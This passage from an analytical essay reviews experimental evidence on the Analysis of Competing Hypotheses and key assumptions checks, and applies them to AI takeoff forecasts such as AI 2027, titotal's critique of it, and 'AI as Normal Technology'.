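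The example has some of the same faults as the takeoff matrix. "No test" and "natural seismic activity" overlap, because natural tremors would be no evidence of a test. Three of the six items concern seismic events in the region, so the analyst may be counting related evidence more than once. The example also has no priors. Rating each item in light of the others gives the analyst more freedom to fit the evidence to a favoured hypothesis, which is the habit Heuer set out to break.

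Dhami and colleagues describe another repair, called Arg-ACH, which keeps the scoring but also has analysts write down their conclusions, the premises behind them and critical questions about each argument. In a study of 20 students, those who used it made their assumptions more explicit than those who used ordinary ACH, but it is unclear whether their judgements were any more accurate. In the takeoff matrix, an analyst would have to state a premise for the 0.2 for task length, perhaps that whatever limits AI research would also slow the growth in the length of task AI can complete. Someone who believes in a late bottleneck would reject that premise, and both sides could then look for evidence about it.

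## Do experiments show that the matrix improves judgement?

A technique can get the arithmetic wrong and still help people who would do worse without it. Many people who teach ACH in intelligence agencies defend it in roughly this way. Mandel and colleagues have often met a "nothing to lose" attitude among these teachers, who hold that the matrix may not always help but does no harm, and that the alternative is to leave analysts to their intuition. The *Tradecraft Primer* makes the stronger claim that ACH has proved highly effective when there is a large amount of data to absorb, but it cites no evidence.

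To check these claims, researchers need people who use ACH, similar people who don't, and a measure of whose judgements are better. The choice of measure matters because a technique could reduce a bias without making anyone more accurate.

### An explosion on a battleship

In an early experiment, published by the Joint Military Intelligence College in 2000, Air Force sergeant Robert Folker gave analysts two problems and compared ACH with less formal approaches. *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (Federation of American Scientists, 2006) reports that he found a significant advantage for ACH. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) calls his results mixed, because ACH helped analysts find the correct answer to only one of the two problems. Each problem had fewer than 20 items of evidence, so the experiment could hardly show how ACH performs with a large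 amount of data.

Cheikes and colleagues based a bigger problem on the explosion in a gun turret of the USS Iowa in April 1989. There were three suspected causes: a crewman rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction produced a spark, or the gun captain hid an incendiary device among the bags. Twenty-four employees of a large research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, read 60 items of evidence in four batches. After each batch they divided 100 points among the three causes. Twelve of them had taken a short ACH tutorial and rated every item against every cause as they read. The other twelve read without the matrix and filled it in at the end. The exercise took about two hours. Later authors usually cite the study as Lehner and colleagues (2008), after the journal version.

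The researchers arranged the evidence so that the early batches favoured ramming and sabotage, while the later ones counted against both. By the end, the researchers thought friction had the best case. People anchored on their early view would be slow to move to friction. The ACH group raised friction from 23 points to 32, and the other group lowered it from 30 to 28.5, but with so few people, chance could easily explain the difference. On average, both groups still put ramming first.

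To measure confirmation bias, the researchers checked whether people who were confident in a cause rated the next batch of evidence as more favourable to it. They did, with a correlation of 0.28 in the ACH group and 0.36 in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. People seldom misread which way the evidence pointed. Of 984 ratings of items that the researchers thought favoured or counted against a cause, only 14 had the opposite sign. Participants showed their bias by giving more weight to evidence for the cause they already preferred.

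ACH did seem to help people with no experience as analysts, whose correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it. Among experienced analysts it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, again not a significant difference. But the comparison for inexperienced people rests on seven who used ACH and five who didn't. The statistical test treats their results as 108 separate observations, although each person supplied nine of them, so the finding looks firmer than it is. One or two stubborn people in the group of five could account for much of the gap.

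### Fifty analysts and four tribes

No one has established what caused the Iowa explosion, so the experiment can't show whether ACH made people more accurate. Mandel and colleagues used a made-up problem whose answer they could calculate. A man from an imaginary region belongs to one of four tribes. The analysts know each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics are in each tribe. For example, 90% of the Conda are under 40, but only 10% of the Acanda are. The analysts also know which of these characteristics the man has, and they judge how likely he is to belong to each tribe.

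Fifty British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience took part. The researchers randomly chose 25 of them to take a half-day course in ACH and then apply its eight steps to the problem. The other 25 approached it however they liked and took the course afterwards.

The analysts who used ACH were slightly less accurate than those who didn't. Their probabilities were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the others, while random numbers would have been wrong by 33. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, because its margin of error runs from ACH being 2 points better to 11 points worse. But the result makes a useful benefit on this problem unlikely.

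ACH did help analysts rate how useful each characteristic was for identifying the tribe. The ACH group's ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, against 0.17 for the untrained group. But analysts in the ACH group who rated usefulness well were no more accurate in their final judgements, whereas those in the untrained group were. Mandel and colleagues speculate that working along the rows of the matrix draws attention to what each item of evidence can distinguish, but that ACH then gives analysts only a crude way to combine the items.

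The numbers in the problem also show why it was particularly hard to solve with ACH. In the last row of this table, a characteristic counts as inconsistent with a tribe if its probability is under 0.5, the same cut-off as in the takeoff matrix.

| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 5% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Probability from the evidence, with equal priors | 36% | 16% | 33% | 15% |
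| Probability from the evidence and the population shares | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |
| Inconsistent items | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The evidence alone slightly favours the Acanda, but they are such a small tribe that they are the least likely answer once the analyst takes the population shares into account. An analyst could interpret all 12 characteristics perfectly, forget the population shares, and pick the least likely answer. ACH has no step for prior probabilities such as these. Dhami and colleagues studied the written work of the same 50 analysts and found that only 3 of the 25 who used ACH considered the population shares, compared with 13 of the 25 who didn't use it.

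Counting inconsistencies doesn't identify the right tribe either. It leaves three tribes tied and ranks the Dengo last, although they are the second most likely. In practice, 20 of the 25 ACH users had at least one tie, compared with 3 of the 16 other analysts who ranked all the tribes. The test would have been fairer to ACH if the tribes had been the same size. But people who argue about takeoff often have strong priors, for instance about diminishing returns, so a test with unequal priors is relevant to them.

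Only 5 of the 25 analysts in the ACH group followed the method's most distinctive rule, which is to rank the tribes by the evidence against them alone. Another 19 also counted supporting evidence. The experiment therefore tested how analysts use ACH after a half-day course, and the results might differ if people followed the method exactly. Still, an agency has more use for knowing how analysts perform in practice. Nine of the 25 ACH users and 8 of the 24 untrained analysts correctly chose the Conda tribe, and guessing would have produced about six correct answers in each group.

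Sixteen of the 25 untrained analysts drew a matrix without being told to, and most of those whose method was clear weighed evidence on both sides. The experiment is therefore better understood as comparing ACH with the structure analysts devise for themselves, rather than with pure intuition, which may be why ACH added so little.

### Rescaling and averaging the answers

The man belongs to exactly one tribe, so the probabilities given for the four tribes should add up to 100%. On average, the ACH group's added up to 177% and the other group's to 154%. People often make this mistake when they consider each hypothesis separately and find some reason to believe it.

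Mandel and colleagues afterwards corrected answers that didn't add up to 100%, replacing each analyst's set with the closest one that did. For example, answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so the correction takes 5 points off each, leaving 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This reduced the average error of all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15 (a 35% fall). Averaging all 50 analysts' corrected answers reduced the error to 9 points (61% below the original). Averaging the corrected answers of just three analysts gave much of the benefit.

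These are large gains for very little work, but some simple comparisons make them less impressive:

| Answers | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 |
| Analysts using ACH | 26 |
| Untrained analysts | 21 |
| All 50 analysts, each corrected to add up to 100% | 15 |
| 25% for every tribe | 13 |
| Each tribe's share of the population | 10 |
| Average of all 50 corrected answers | 9 |

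Someone who ignored the evidence and answered 25% for every tribe would have beaten the typical analyst, even after the correction. Copying the population shares would have done nearly as well as the average of all 50 analysts' answers. Averaging also reduced the error of random numbers by a similar amount, because the average of many random answers is close to 25% for each tribe. But averaging improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes and didn't improve the ranking from random numbers, which is better evidence that the analysts knew something. The ranking matters because the population shares give a small error but put the wrong tribe first.

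The correction is easy to apply to takeoff forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to gradual takeoff, 30% to rapid takeoff and 40% to a bottleneck. These add up to 120%, so dividing each by 1.2 gives 42%, 25% and 33%. The new figures are consistent with each other, though they may still be wrong. In the tribe experiment, dividing by the total worked slightly better than subtracting the same amount from each figure.

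Averaging takeoff forecasts is more doubtful. The average of Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 50% for a software-only explosion is 35%, which neither believes. In the tribe problem everyone had the same complete information, and some of their mistakes cancelled out. Takeoff forecasters read much of the same material and may make the same mistakes. If they all overrate the growth in task length, for example, averaging won't remove the error. An average also hides why the forecasts differ.

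There is some evidence from real intelligence work that combining judgements helps. Mandel and colleagues describe a study by Stastny and Lehner (2018) of a classified prediction market in which American analysts forecast the kinds of events they normally write about. The market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than those analysts had reached on the same questions by the usual methods. Participants could see the combined estimate while forecasting, so they may have learned from each other as well as benefited from the averaging.

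### Vaguer evidence and other participants

A supporter of ACH could reply that real analysts rarely get exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel therefore ran an experiment with vaguer evidence. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and asked them to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The evidence included background checks that described one answer as "likely" and informants whose reliability ranged from complete to unknown. Participants had already said what probability they attached to each term, so the researchers could calculate what each person's own numbers implied.

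ACH gave no advantage on any of several tests of consistency. With or without it, people changed their minds less than their own estimates implied they should, and gave different answers to equivalent cases. The ACH group also scored some evidence as favouring one hypothesis when it fitted both equally well. The participants weren't analysts, and the experiment measured the consistency of their judgements but not their accuracy.

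Karvetski and Mandel also summarise a 2020 experiment they ran with Irwin, in which people playing the role of analysts gave probabilities before and after using ACH. Their probabilities were less consistent with each other afterwards. When the researchers averaged the probabilities across participants, the averages were more accurate before ACH than after, and the gap grew as more people were included. Participants also treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent evidence, and did so more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. People filling in a takeoff matrix could easily double-count related rows in the same way.

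Whitesmith (2020), in *Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, tested whether ACH reduces bias, using the version the British government taught its intelligence analysts. The scenario came from the intelligence on Iraq's supposed weapons programmes. ACH had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on how much the order of the evidence influenced people. The sample was fairly small, giving the experiment only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

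Maegherman and colleagues tested a larger sample, 191 law students, who read about a suspect and chose what further evidence to collect. Half learned ACH, while the others only read about cognitive bias. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect, and they reached similar views of the suspect's guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix, so the study was partly a test of whether people will use it.

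The layout of the matrix may matter too. In another experiment, 161 students and staff at a British university saw evidence about two hypotheses in one of three forms: a matrix with the hypotheses across the top, as in ACH, a matrix with the hypotheses down the side, or paragraphs of text. The researchers designed the problem so that people who counted only supporting evidence would choose a different answer from people who considered the evidence against each hypothesis. Most people who had the hypotheses down the side considered the evidence against them, while a small majority of those with the ACH layout seemed to count only support. The researchers think putting the hypotheses down the side helps because people find it easier to read along a row and can then deal with one hypothesis at a time. The experiment used only one problem, but it is easy to put the hypotheses down the side of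 a takeoff matrix.

The same researchers gave ACH-style matrices to 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets who hadn't been trained in ACH. About two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides, 19% relied only on the supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on the evidence against. Nearly all of those who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, but only three of the nine who relied on the evidence against, as ACH recommends, changed theirs. Heuer designed ACH for people who look for support for a favourite hypothesis, and they were a minority here. But these participants had no reason to have a favourite, unlike someone who has argued publicly for an intelligence explosion since 2008.

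### Replacing one bias with its opposite

Chang, Tetlock and colleagues argued in 2018 that a technique meant to reduce bias could make judgement worse. One of their reasons is that many biases have an opposite. People can be too confident or not confident enough, and they can cling to a hypothesis or abandon it too quickly. A technique that always pushes in one direction harms people who already err in that direction, though it helps those with the opposite bias.

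Mandel and Barnes found in 2014 that the strategic forecasts they studied were underconfident, although intelligence teachers often worry about overconfidence. Suppose events that an analyst gives a 70% chance happen 85% of the time. A technique that teaches the analyst to doubt more might lower the forecast to 60%, making it worse. An agency that had kept a record of past forecasts would know to raise the forecast instead. Mandel and colleagues recommend this kind of correction, but it needs many forecasts with known outcomes, and no one has those for takeoff.

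Chang and colleagues also argue that structured techniques can add noise, meaning unjustified differences between judgements, because each step requires another small judgement and people make these inconsistently. An example adapted from Mandel and colleagues shows how this can reverse a ranking. Two analysts agree that five observations count mildly against a rapid takeoff and three count more strongly against a bottleneck. One uses the "highly inconsistent" score freely and gives the three observations two points each, so a bottleneck has six points against it, rapid takeoff has five, and rapid takeoff ranks higher. The other keeps that score for extreme cases and gives the three observations one point each, so a bottleneck has only three points against it and ranks higher.

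The experiments support the argument about noise better than the argument about opposite biases. Dhami and colleagues found that in the tribe problem, only 1 of the 25 ACH users applied the scoring rule consistently from one item to the next, compared with 4 of the 9 untrained analysts whose scoring could be checked. No experiment described here shows ACH making people who were biased towards a hypothesis biased against it. The nine Dutch analysts who ignored supporting evidence may show what such a bias against a hypothesis would look like, but nobody had taught them ACH.

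### What happens inside the agencies

Researchers would learn more by following real intelligence reports, noting which techniques the analysts used, and checking whose judgements turned out to be right. Artner and colleagues tried a smaller version of this for RAND, interviewing analysts and reviewing a limited sample of intelligence products to see how often the techniques appeared and how useful they seemed. They described the work as a pilot that offered no definitive conclusions about the techniques' value.

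A review like this can show whether reports that use the techniques cover more possibilities or explain their reasoning more clearly. This is useful because readers can't challenge an assumption that the author never mentions. But the reviewers didn't know which judgements were right, so they couldn't tell whether the techniques had made any report more accurate. A report with five well-explained scenarios can still put its highest probability on the wrong one. Analysts may also use the techniques when they have more time or an unusually good team, which would improve the reports with or without the techniques.

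In *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation on structured techniques, Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one American agency, and about one in three said they never used the techniques. Analysts were more likely to use them if they had taken training or thought them valuable, but use was not significantly linked to time pressure. In an earlier study, Army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions, perhaps out of stubbornness or because they had noticed that it didn't help much.

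### Why reviews of the evidence disagree

Coulthart also reviewed the research on 12 techniques and found moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. But Wilcox and Mandel (2024), in *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique*, found that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm, although parts of it might be useful. They advised agencies not to make analysts learn or use ACH.

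The reviewers disagree partly because they counted different things as evidence. Coulthart drew a random sample from more than 2,000 studies. Only a handful of experiments on ACH existed, so most of those studies must have been about something else, such as how groups come up with ideas or how people weigh evidence. Such studies can support one part of ACH without showing that the whole technique works. Wilcox and Mandel looked only at tests of ACH itself and found six experiments, described in seven articles.

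This narrower approach leaves out some related work. For example, Stromer-Galley and colleagues (2021) compared unaided reasoning with a fixed-order technique and with TRACE, a more flexible online tool. The fixed-order technique had no matrix and let supporting evidence count towards the ranking, so the comparison can't settle whether ACH works. It does address how much freedom to give the user, which may matter more to someone designing a new method.

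Timing also explains part of the disagreement. Coulthart published the review in a journal in 2017, before most of the experiments described above. The older studies rarely measured accuracy. They mostly tested whether ACH reduced confirmation bias, and the Iowa experiment found that it did so only for people who weren't analysts. For these reasons, Mandel and colleagues consider Coulthart's favourable verdict unwarranted.

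Some of Coulthart's own findings fit badly with the verdict on ACH. The review and an experiment with 21 graduate students both suggested that weighing evidence matters more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis. ACH instead ranks hypotheses by counting the evidence against them. Coulthart also found that conflict tends to improve analysis, which favours devil's advocacy, and that people working face to face come up with less creative ideas. A group listing takeoff hypotheses might therefore do better if its members wrote their lists separately before meeting.

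Mandel is not a neutral judge of this research, since he helped run three of the experiments that found no benefit. But the battleship experiment, Whitesmith's and the one with law students were run by other researchers, and they did not find that ACH reliably helped either. The later review has the better evidence on whether ACH as a whole improves judgement. However, six experiments are not many, and some were small. They are stronger evidence against a large general benefit than they are for harm.

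### From the experiments to the takeoff dispute

All these experiments gave people the hypotheses, so they barely tested the first step of ACH, which is to list the possibilities. An experiment that gives participants all four tribes can't show whether ACH helps people think of a missing one. That first step could be the most valuable one for takeoff. In the earlier example, adding a late bottleneck to the matrix reduced the probability of gradual takeoff from 49% to 26%, a bigger change than most arguments about a single cell would produce.

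The evidence was mostly fixed as well, except in the experiment with law students. People who argue about takeoff have to decide what counts as evidence, and new models and measurements keep arriving. They can also spend months on the question, while the participants in the battleship experiment had about two hours. More time might help people learn to use the matrix properly, or just give them longer to defend what they already think. None of the experiments followed people who chose indicators in advance and came back to them later, so there is no direct evidence on whether step 8 works.

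Most of the tests in this research either had a correct answer or let researchers check people's reasoning against the numbers they gave. The takeoff question has no answer yet, and nobody can look up the priors as the analysts could in the tribe problem. Mandel and colleagues accept that their problem was unrealistically neat, but see no reason why ACH should help with messy problems if it doesn't help with a neat one. Their argument is persuasive for combining evidence, since vague evidence is no easier to combine than exact percentages. It is less persuasive for listing hypotheses or explaining a judgement to someone else, because the neat problem gave people little need to do either.

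Heuer's hope that ACH would help people understand their disagreements has been tested even less. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment by Convertino and others in which nine groups of three students worked together using a version of ACH. All the groups showed confirmation bias, and it was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. The experiment had no comparison groups working without ACH, so it can't show whether the technique helped. It suggests that a matrix filled in entirely by people who expect an intelligence explosion, or entirely by people who doubt it, would be less trustworthy than one the two sides filled in together.

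In the battleship experiment, participants nearly always agreed with the researchers about whether an item of evidence supported or undermined a hypothesis, but gave more weight to items that favoured their own view. If the same is true of takeoff, Erdil and Kokotajlo might both mark fast growth in task length as evidence against a bottleneck but disagree about how strong that evidence is. A matrix of Cs and Is would not show this disagreement unless they each also wrote down how probable that growth would be with a bottleneck and without one.

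## What does a key assumptions check find in a takeoff forecast?

In the takeoff matrix, a bottleneck's low rank depended on one number, the 0.2 for fast growth in task length. That number depended on a premise about what limits AI research. An analyst using ACH might notice the premise in step 6, after filling in the whole matrix, whereas a key assumptions check begins with the premises.

### The procedure

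*RT Handbook v6*, a US Army manual for the "red teams" that challenge a staff's thinking, describes the check in four steps. It suggests spending an hour or two on them at the start of a project and going back over the assumptions before the judgement is final. With the questions the handbook recommends, the procedure is as follows:

1. Write down the conclusion where everyone can see it.
2. List the premises it needs, including the ones nobody has stated.
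3. Ask of each premise why it must be true and what supports it.
4. Ask what circumstances or new information would make it false, and whether it was truer in the past than it is now.
5. Keep the premises that the conclusion can't do without, and write down how the conclusion would change if each one failed.

Step 2 is the hardest, because people often hold these beliefs without being aware of them and so never think to question them.

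The hunt for the Washington sniper in October 2002 is a simple example. Many people involved believed they were looking for a white man, acting alone, in a white van or truck. Witnesses had mentioned a white van, but white vans are common in a big city, so this was weak evidence. The assumption also mattered a great deal, because police used it to decide which vehicles to stop. The killers were a man and a seventeen-year-old boy, both Black, in a blue Chevrolet. A key assumptions check wouldn't have found them, but it might have made the police less quick to ignore blue cars.

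In the handbook's check, analysts also ask whether an assumption is really an uncertainty. If it is, they should stop relying on it and tell the reader that it could prove true or false.

### Does the check improve judgement?

There is very little direct evidence that a key assumptions check works. Artner and colleagues list it among the most common techniques in American intelligence, but found little or no evidence on whether any particular technique prevents the errors it is meant to prevent. The check is also hard to study. Unlike alternative scenarios, it may leave no trace in the finished report, so a reviewer can't easily tell which reports had one. Coulthart's review of 12 techniques, in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, found moderate to strong evidence for three. The key assumptions check wasn't one of them, possibly only because hardly anyone had studied it.

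The closest experiment tested a related technique, the premortem, in which people imagine that a plan has already failed and then explain why. *The premortem* describes a 2010 study by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. The study measured confidence, not accuracy, so the premortem may have improved the students' judgment of the plan or only made them more pessimistic about it.

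Questioning a belief can also backfire. Artner and colleagues mention academic studies in which devil's advocacy sometimes made people more confident in the view they already preferred. People who have challenged an assumption only perfunctorily may feel entitled to keep it.

The argument for the check is therefore mostly common sense. It takes little effort, and writing down one's premises seems unlikely to do much harm. Heuer defended ACH in a similar way in 2010, when other intelligence teachers suggested testing it, but the experiments on ACH give that defence little support. The key assumptions check does require less of its users, since they don't have to combine the evidence into a ranking, the step ACH users got wrong in the tribe problem.

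### How *AI 2027* reaches its dates

*AI 2027* is a good forecast to check because its authors at the AI Futures Project, a small organisation, published their reasoning and some of their code alongside the story. In the story, AI takes over the programming work at a leading AI company in March 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. Two supplements explain these dates.

The timelines supplement forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that can do the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as a human and far more cheaply. One of its two methods extends a trend measured by METR in the length of tasks AI can complete, counted in human working time. The forecasters started from tasks of 15 minutes, which AI could complete 80% of the time in early 2025, and assumed that this length was doubling every 4.5 months. They then chose the task length at which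 an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half, while Eli Lifland chose ten years to allow for the ways in which METR's tasks are easier than real work.

The forecasters gave about 40% probability to steady doubling and about 40% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the one before. They added a few months for the AI to become cheap, then shortened the result because AI would speed up the research along the way. They ran the calculation many times with different inputs to produce a range of dates.

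The forecasters preferred their other method, which starts from the date when they expect AI to match the best people on a set of research-engineering tests. They then add time for each way a real job is harder than the tests, such as larger codebases and slower feedback.

The takeoff supplement covers what happens next. The authors estimate how long human researchers would need, without AI's help, to get from each milestone to the next:

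- about 4 years from a superhuman coder to an AI that matches the best human researchers at every part of the work
- about 19 years from there to an AI far better than any human researcher
- about 95 years from there to superintelligence in every field

They then estimate how much AI speeds up research, starting at 5 times the human pace and rising to 25, 250 and 2,000 times at the successive milestones. If the speed rises by a constant percentage for each year's worth of progress within a step, the 118 years of work take about ten months, close to the story's March to December.

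None of the authors gave 2027 as their median date. They presented the story as a plausible future, which makes step 1 of the check harder than it looks. The claim that this will happen in 2027 requires every assumption to be true, while the claim that it could happen then requires only that the combination not be far-fetched. Many readers probably remember the stronger claim.

### The assumptions behind the forecast

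The table lists six assumptions that the story's dates depend on. The task-length figures are based on a 2,000-hour working year and leave out the adjustments for cost and for AI's help with research. The takeoff figures use the authors' 4, 19 and 95 years.

| Assumption | Support | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Task length keeps doubling quickly, and each doubling takes less time than the last | METR's measurements support quick doubling; the shortening rests mostly on argument | With steady doubling, AI needs 45 months to reach six-week tasks, instead of 29 |
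| An AI that can do long enough test tasks can do the coding in real AI research | The forecasters' judgement; Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's | With steady doubling, Lifland's threshold adds 28 months to Jurkovic's; if the tests are too unlike research, no threshold is high enough |
| AI speeds up research well before it can do all the coding | Mostly researchers' impressions in early 2025; METR has since found faster progress inside Anthropic | The superhuman coder arrives later, perhaps by years |
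| AI can go on to automate the rest of research, including the choice of what to try | Rapid progress in coding and mathematics, but less evidence about choosing good questions | Human judgement sets the pace, and takeoff stalls after the coding milestone |
| A shortage of computing power for experiments doesn't hold research back much | The authors' estimates; companies keep most of the relevant data private | If the shortage limits the speed-up to 25 times, takeoff lasts about five years |
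| Gains compound, so that each advance speeds up the next | The logic of the feedback loop, with no completed example | If the speed-up stays at 5 times, takeoff lasts about 24 years |

The assumptions about test tasks and early speed-ups mainly affect when takeoff begins. How long it lasts depends on the assumptions about full automation, computing power and compounding. Someone could therefore reject every date in the timelines supplement and still expect a ten-month takeoff, perhaps in the 2040s, or accept March 2027 for the superhuman coder and expect the rest of takeoff to last decades.

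The last two rows also show that the same calculation, with the same estimates of how much research remains, can produce all three takeoff hypotheses. With the forecast's speed-ups, takeoff lasts under a year. Limiting the speed-up to 25 times gives a gradual takeoff, and holding it constant at 5 times gives a result that looks like a persistent bottleneck.

### An outsider reads the code

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of *AI 2027* that focused on the timelines supplement and its roughly 300 lines of code. Titotal asked much the same questions an analyst would ask in a key assumptions check, though he didn't present the critique as one, and spent far more than an hour or two on them.

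Titotal's most striking finding concerned the faster curve. The authors had described it in words, so titotal worked out the equation. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the total time for any number of doublings can never exceed a fixed limit:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

After t months, the length of task that AI can complete is

15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

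which becomes infinite at 45 months. Beyond that point the formula stops making sense, and for 2030 it gives a negative number with an imaginary part. The 45-month limit also doesn't depend on how capable AI is at the start. Replacing 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds delays the arrival of six-week tasks by only about 15 months. A Reddit user made the same replacement in the team's simulation, and the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

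Titotal accepted that a curve can be useful over a short period even if it eventually breaks down, and the forecasters needed this one only until AI reached their threshold. But the choice of curve strongly affects the forecast even within that period. Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed by a factor of 80 about how long the tasks needed to be. On the faster curve, that disagreement changes the date by less than eight months, so the shape of the curve matters much more than the task length on which they openly differed.

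METR's data didn't settle the shape. Task length had doubled about every seven months over 2019–2025 and every three and a half months over 2024–2025, but the more recent figure rested on few models. Titotal showed that several different curves could fit the same points and then lead to very different futures. The same thing happens with three simple readings of the trend, all starting from 15-minute tasks:

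| Reading of the trend | Months to six-week tasks | Months to ten-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The recent speed-up was temporary, and doubling takes 7 months | 70 | 114 |
| Growth has settled at a faster pace, and doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 | 73 |
| Growth keeps accelerating, and each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 | 37 |

The forecasters gave several reasons for expecting acceleration, but titotal found none of them strong enough to support this particular curve. One reason was that the delay between finishing a model and releasing it had reportedly fallen from about seven months for OpenAI's GPT-4 to one month for xAI's Grok 3. But titotal pointed out that a shrinking delay suggests slower progress. Suppose a company releases two models 24 months apart and task length doubles five times between them, or once every 4.8 months. If the company held back the older model for seven months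 and the newer one for one month, it finished them 30 months apart, so the true doubling time was six months.

Another reason was that longer tasks may need few extra skills. The authors guessed that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. Each jump is roughly six doublings, so the guess matches the 10% rule, but titotal doubted it. An amateur can often get through a week-long project by following tutorials, but a year-long project usually needs experience, and AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

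Another argument in the forecast is that an AI better than people at everything could do tasks of any length, so the curve must steepen eventually. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the steepening had begun in 2025 or would happen at 10% per doubling.

The code made some of these assumptions hard to see. The simulations varied many inputs, so the spread of dates looked like a full account of the uncertainty, but the original version used exactly 10% and 15 minutes in every run. Titotal also found places where the written explanation misdescribed the code. Even the option labeled exponential was no longer exponential once the model included the speed-up from AI's help with research. Someone checking only the written explanation could have missed much of this, because the unstated premises of a numerical forecast are often in its code.

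Titotal's check covered the forecast of when AI would automate coding but not the takeoff supplement, so we can't use it to judge whether the ten months are too short.

### The authors' reply and later forecasts

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. He agreed to remove the argument about release delays and correct the written explanation, but still disagreed about the method. By then he had released a new version of the model that treated the 10% as uncertain. Titotal thought the new version addressed some of the objections but not most.

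There is a reasonable case for building a rough model, because people have to plan for AI whether or not anyone has a good one, and a rough model with published code is easier to criticise than a hunch. Titotal could find the problem with the 45-month limit only because the forecast was published in enough detail to expose it. But a simulation can also make a hunch seem as well supported as a measurement.

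The AI Futures Project replaced its model at the end of 2025. In the new model, AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding, and largely for that reason the forecast for full automation of coding is years later than in the old model. The size of this early speedup was one of the less well-supported assumptions in the table.

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecasters had added newer models and a revised set of METR measurements, and they now thought task length was doubling faster. Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time went from 5.5 months to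 4, and Lifland's to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the task length required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The shorter doubling time is better supported than the shorter threshold. It comes from measurements, though the forecasters had to decide how to interpret them, while the threshold is one person's impression of one model. As a rough calculation, suppose AI could complete one-hour tasks 80% of the time in early 2026. With steady doubling every 5.5 months, it would take 69 months to reach three-year tasks. Reducing the doubling time to 4 months brings this down to 50 months, and also reducing the threshold to one year brings it down to 44. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the doubling time. But 44 months from early 2026 is around the end of 2029, over a year later than Kokotajlo's median, so his forecast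 still depends on progress speeding up.

Kokotajlo also checked the new date against the original story, estimating that events were moving about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* had described. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At 65% of the speed, that becomes about 35 months, or March 2028, which roughly agrees with the new forecast. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the calculation assumes that events will keep following the story at a constant fraction of its speed.

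### Checking a sceptical forecast

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published "AI as Normal Technology" in the same month as *AI 2027*. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, but over decades, with people remaining in control. They reject the idea of a sudden jump to superintelligence. Their conclusion also depends on assumptions, even though their essay contains no simulation to examine.

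One key assumption is that people and institutions adopt technology slowly. History provides good evidence for this. Factories had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. However, Kokotajlo reports that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion about nine months after release. That is very fast for a new product, but sales alone don't refute the assumption, because customers can buy a tool long before they reorganise their work around it.

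Another assumption is that AI must learn much of what it needs from slow experience in the real world. Driverless cars support this, since companies have spent years collecting experience on roads and dealing with rare situations. The assumption applies less well to programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer in seconds. AI research lies somewhere in between.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can do much better than trained people at some important tasks, such as forecasting and persuasion. They expect teams of people with simple tools to keep up. AI's recent results in mathematics don't test this directly, because mathematicians don't have to deal with unpredictable events or people who resist persuasion, but they do make it harder to argue for a general ceiling near human ability.

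The assumption that matters most for takeoff is that abilities inside a laboratory have limited effects until other people adopt them. In *AI 2027*, the feedback loop needs only one adopter, the AI company itself, which can start using a new system the day it works. Hospitals and banks could take thirty years to adopt AI without slowing that loop. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a system still needs access to money, machines and people before it can do much, and that people can refuse it that access. This is a serious argument about power and safety, but it doesn't show that AI's abilities will grow slowly. If the assumption fails, takeoff could be fast even if they are right that AI will spread slowly through the economy.

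Because the essay has no equations, its weak points are harder to find than the 45-month limit. But "decades" is also a quantitative forecast, and the essay contains no calculation showing which assumptions would have to fail for the change to take years instead. Asking Narayanan and Kapoor for one would be fairer to both sides than assuming that slow change needs no defence.

### A weak assumption may still be true

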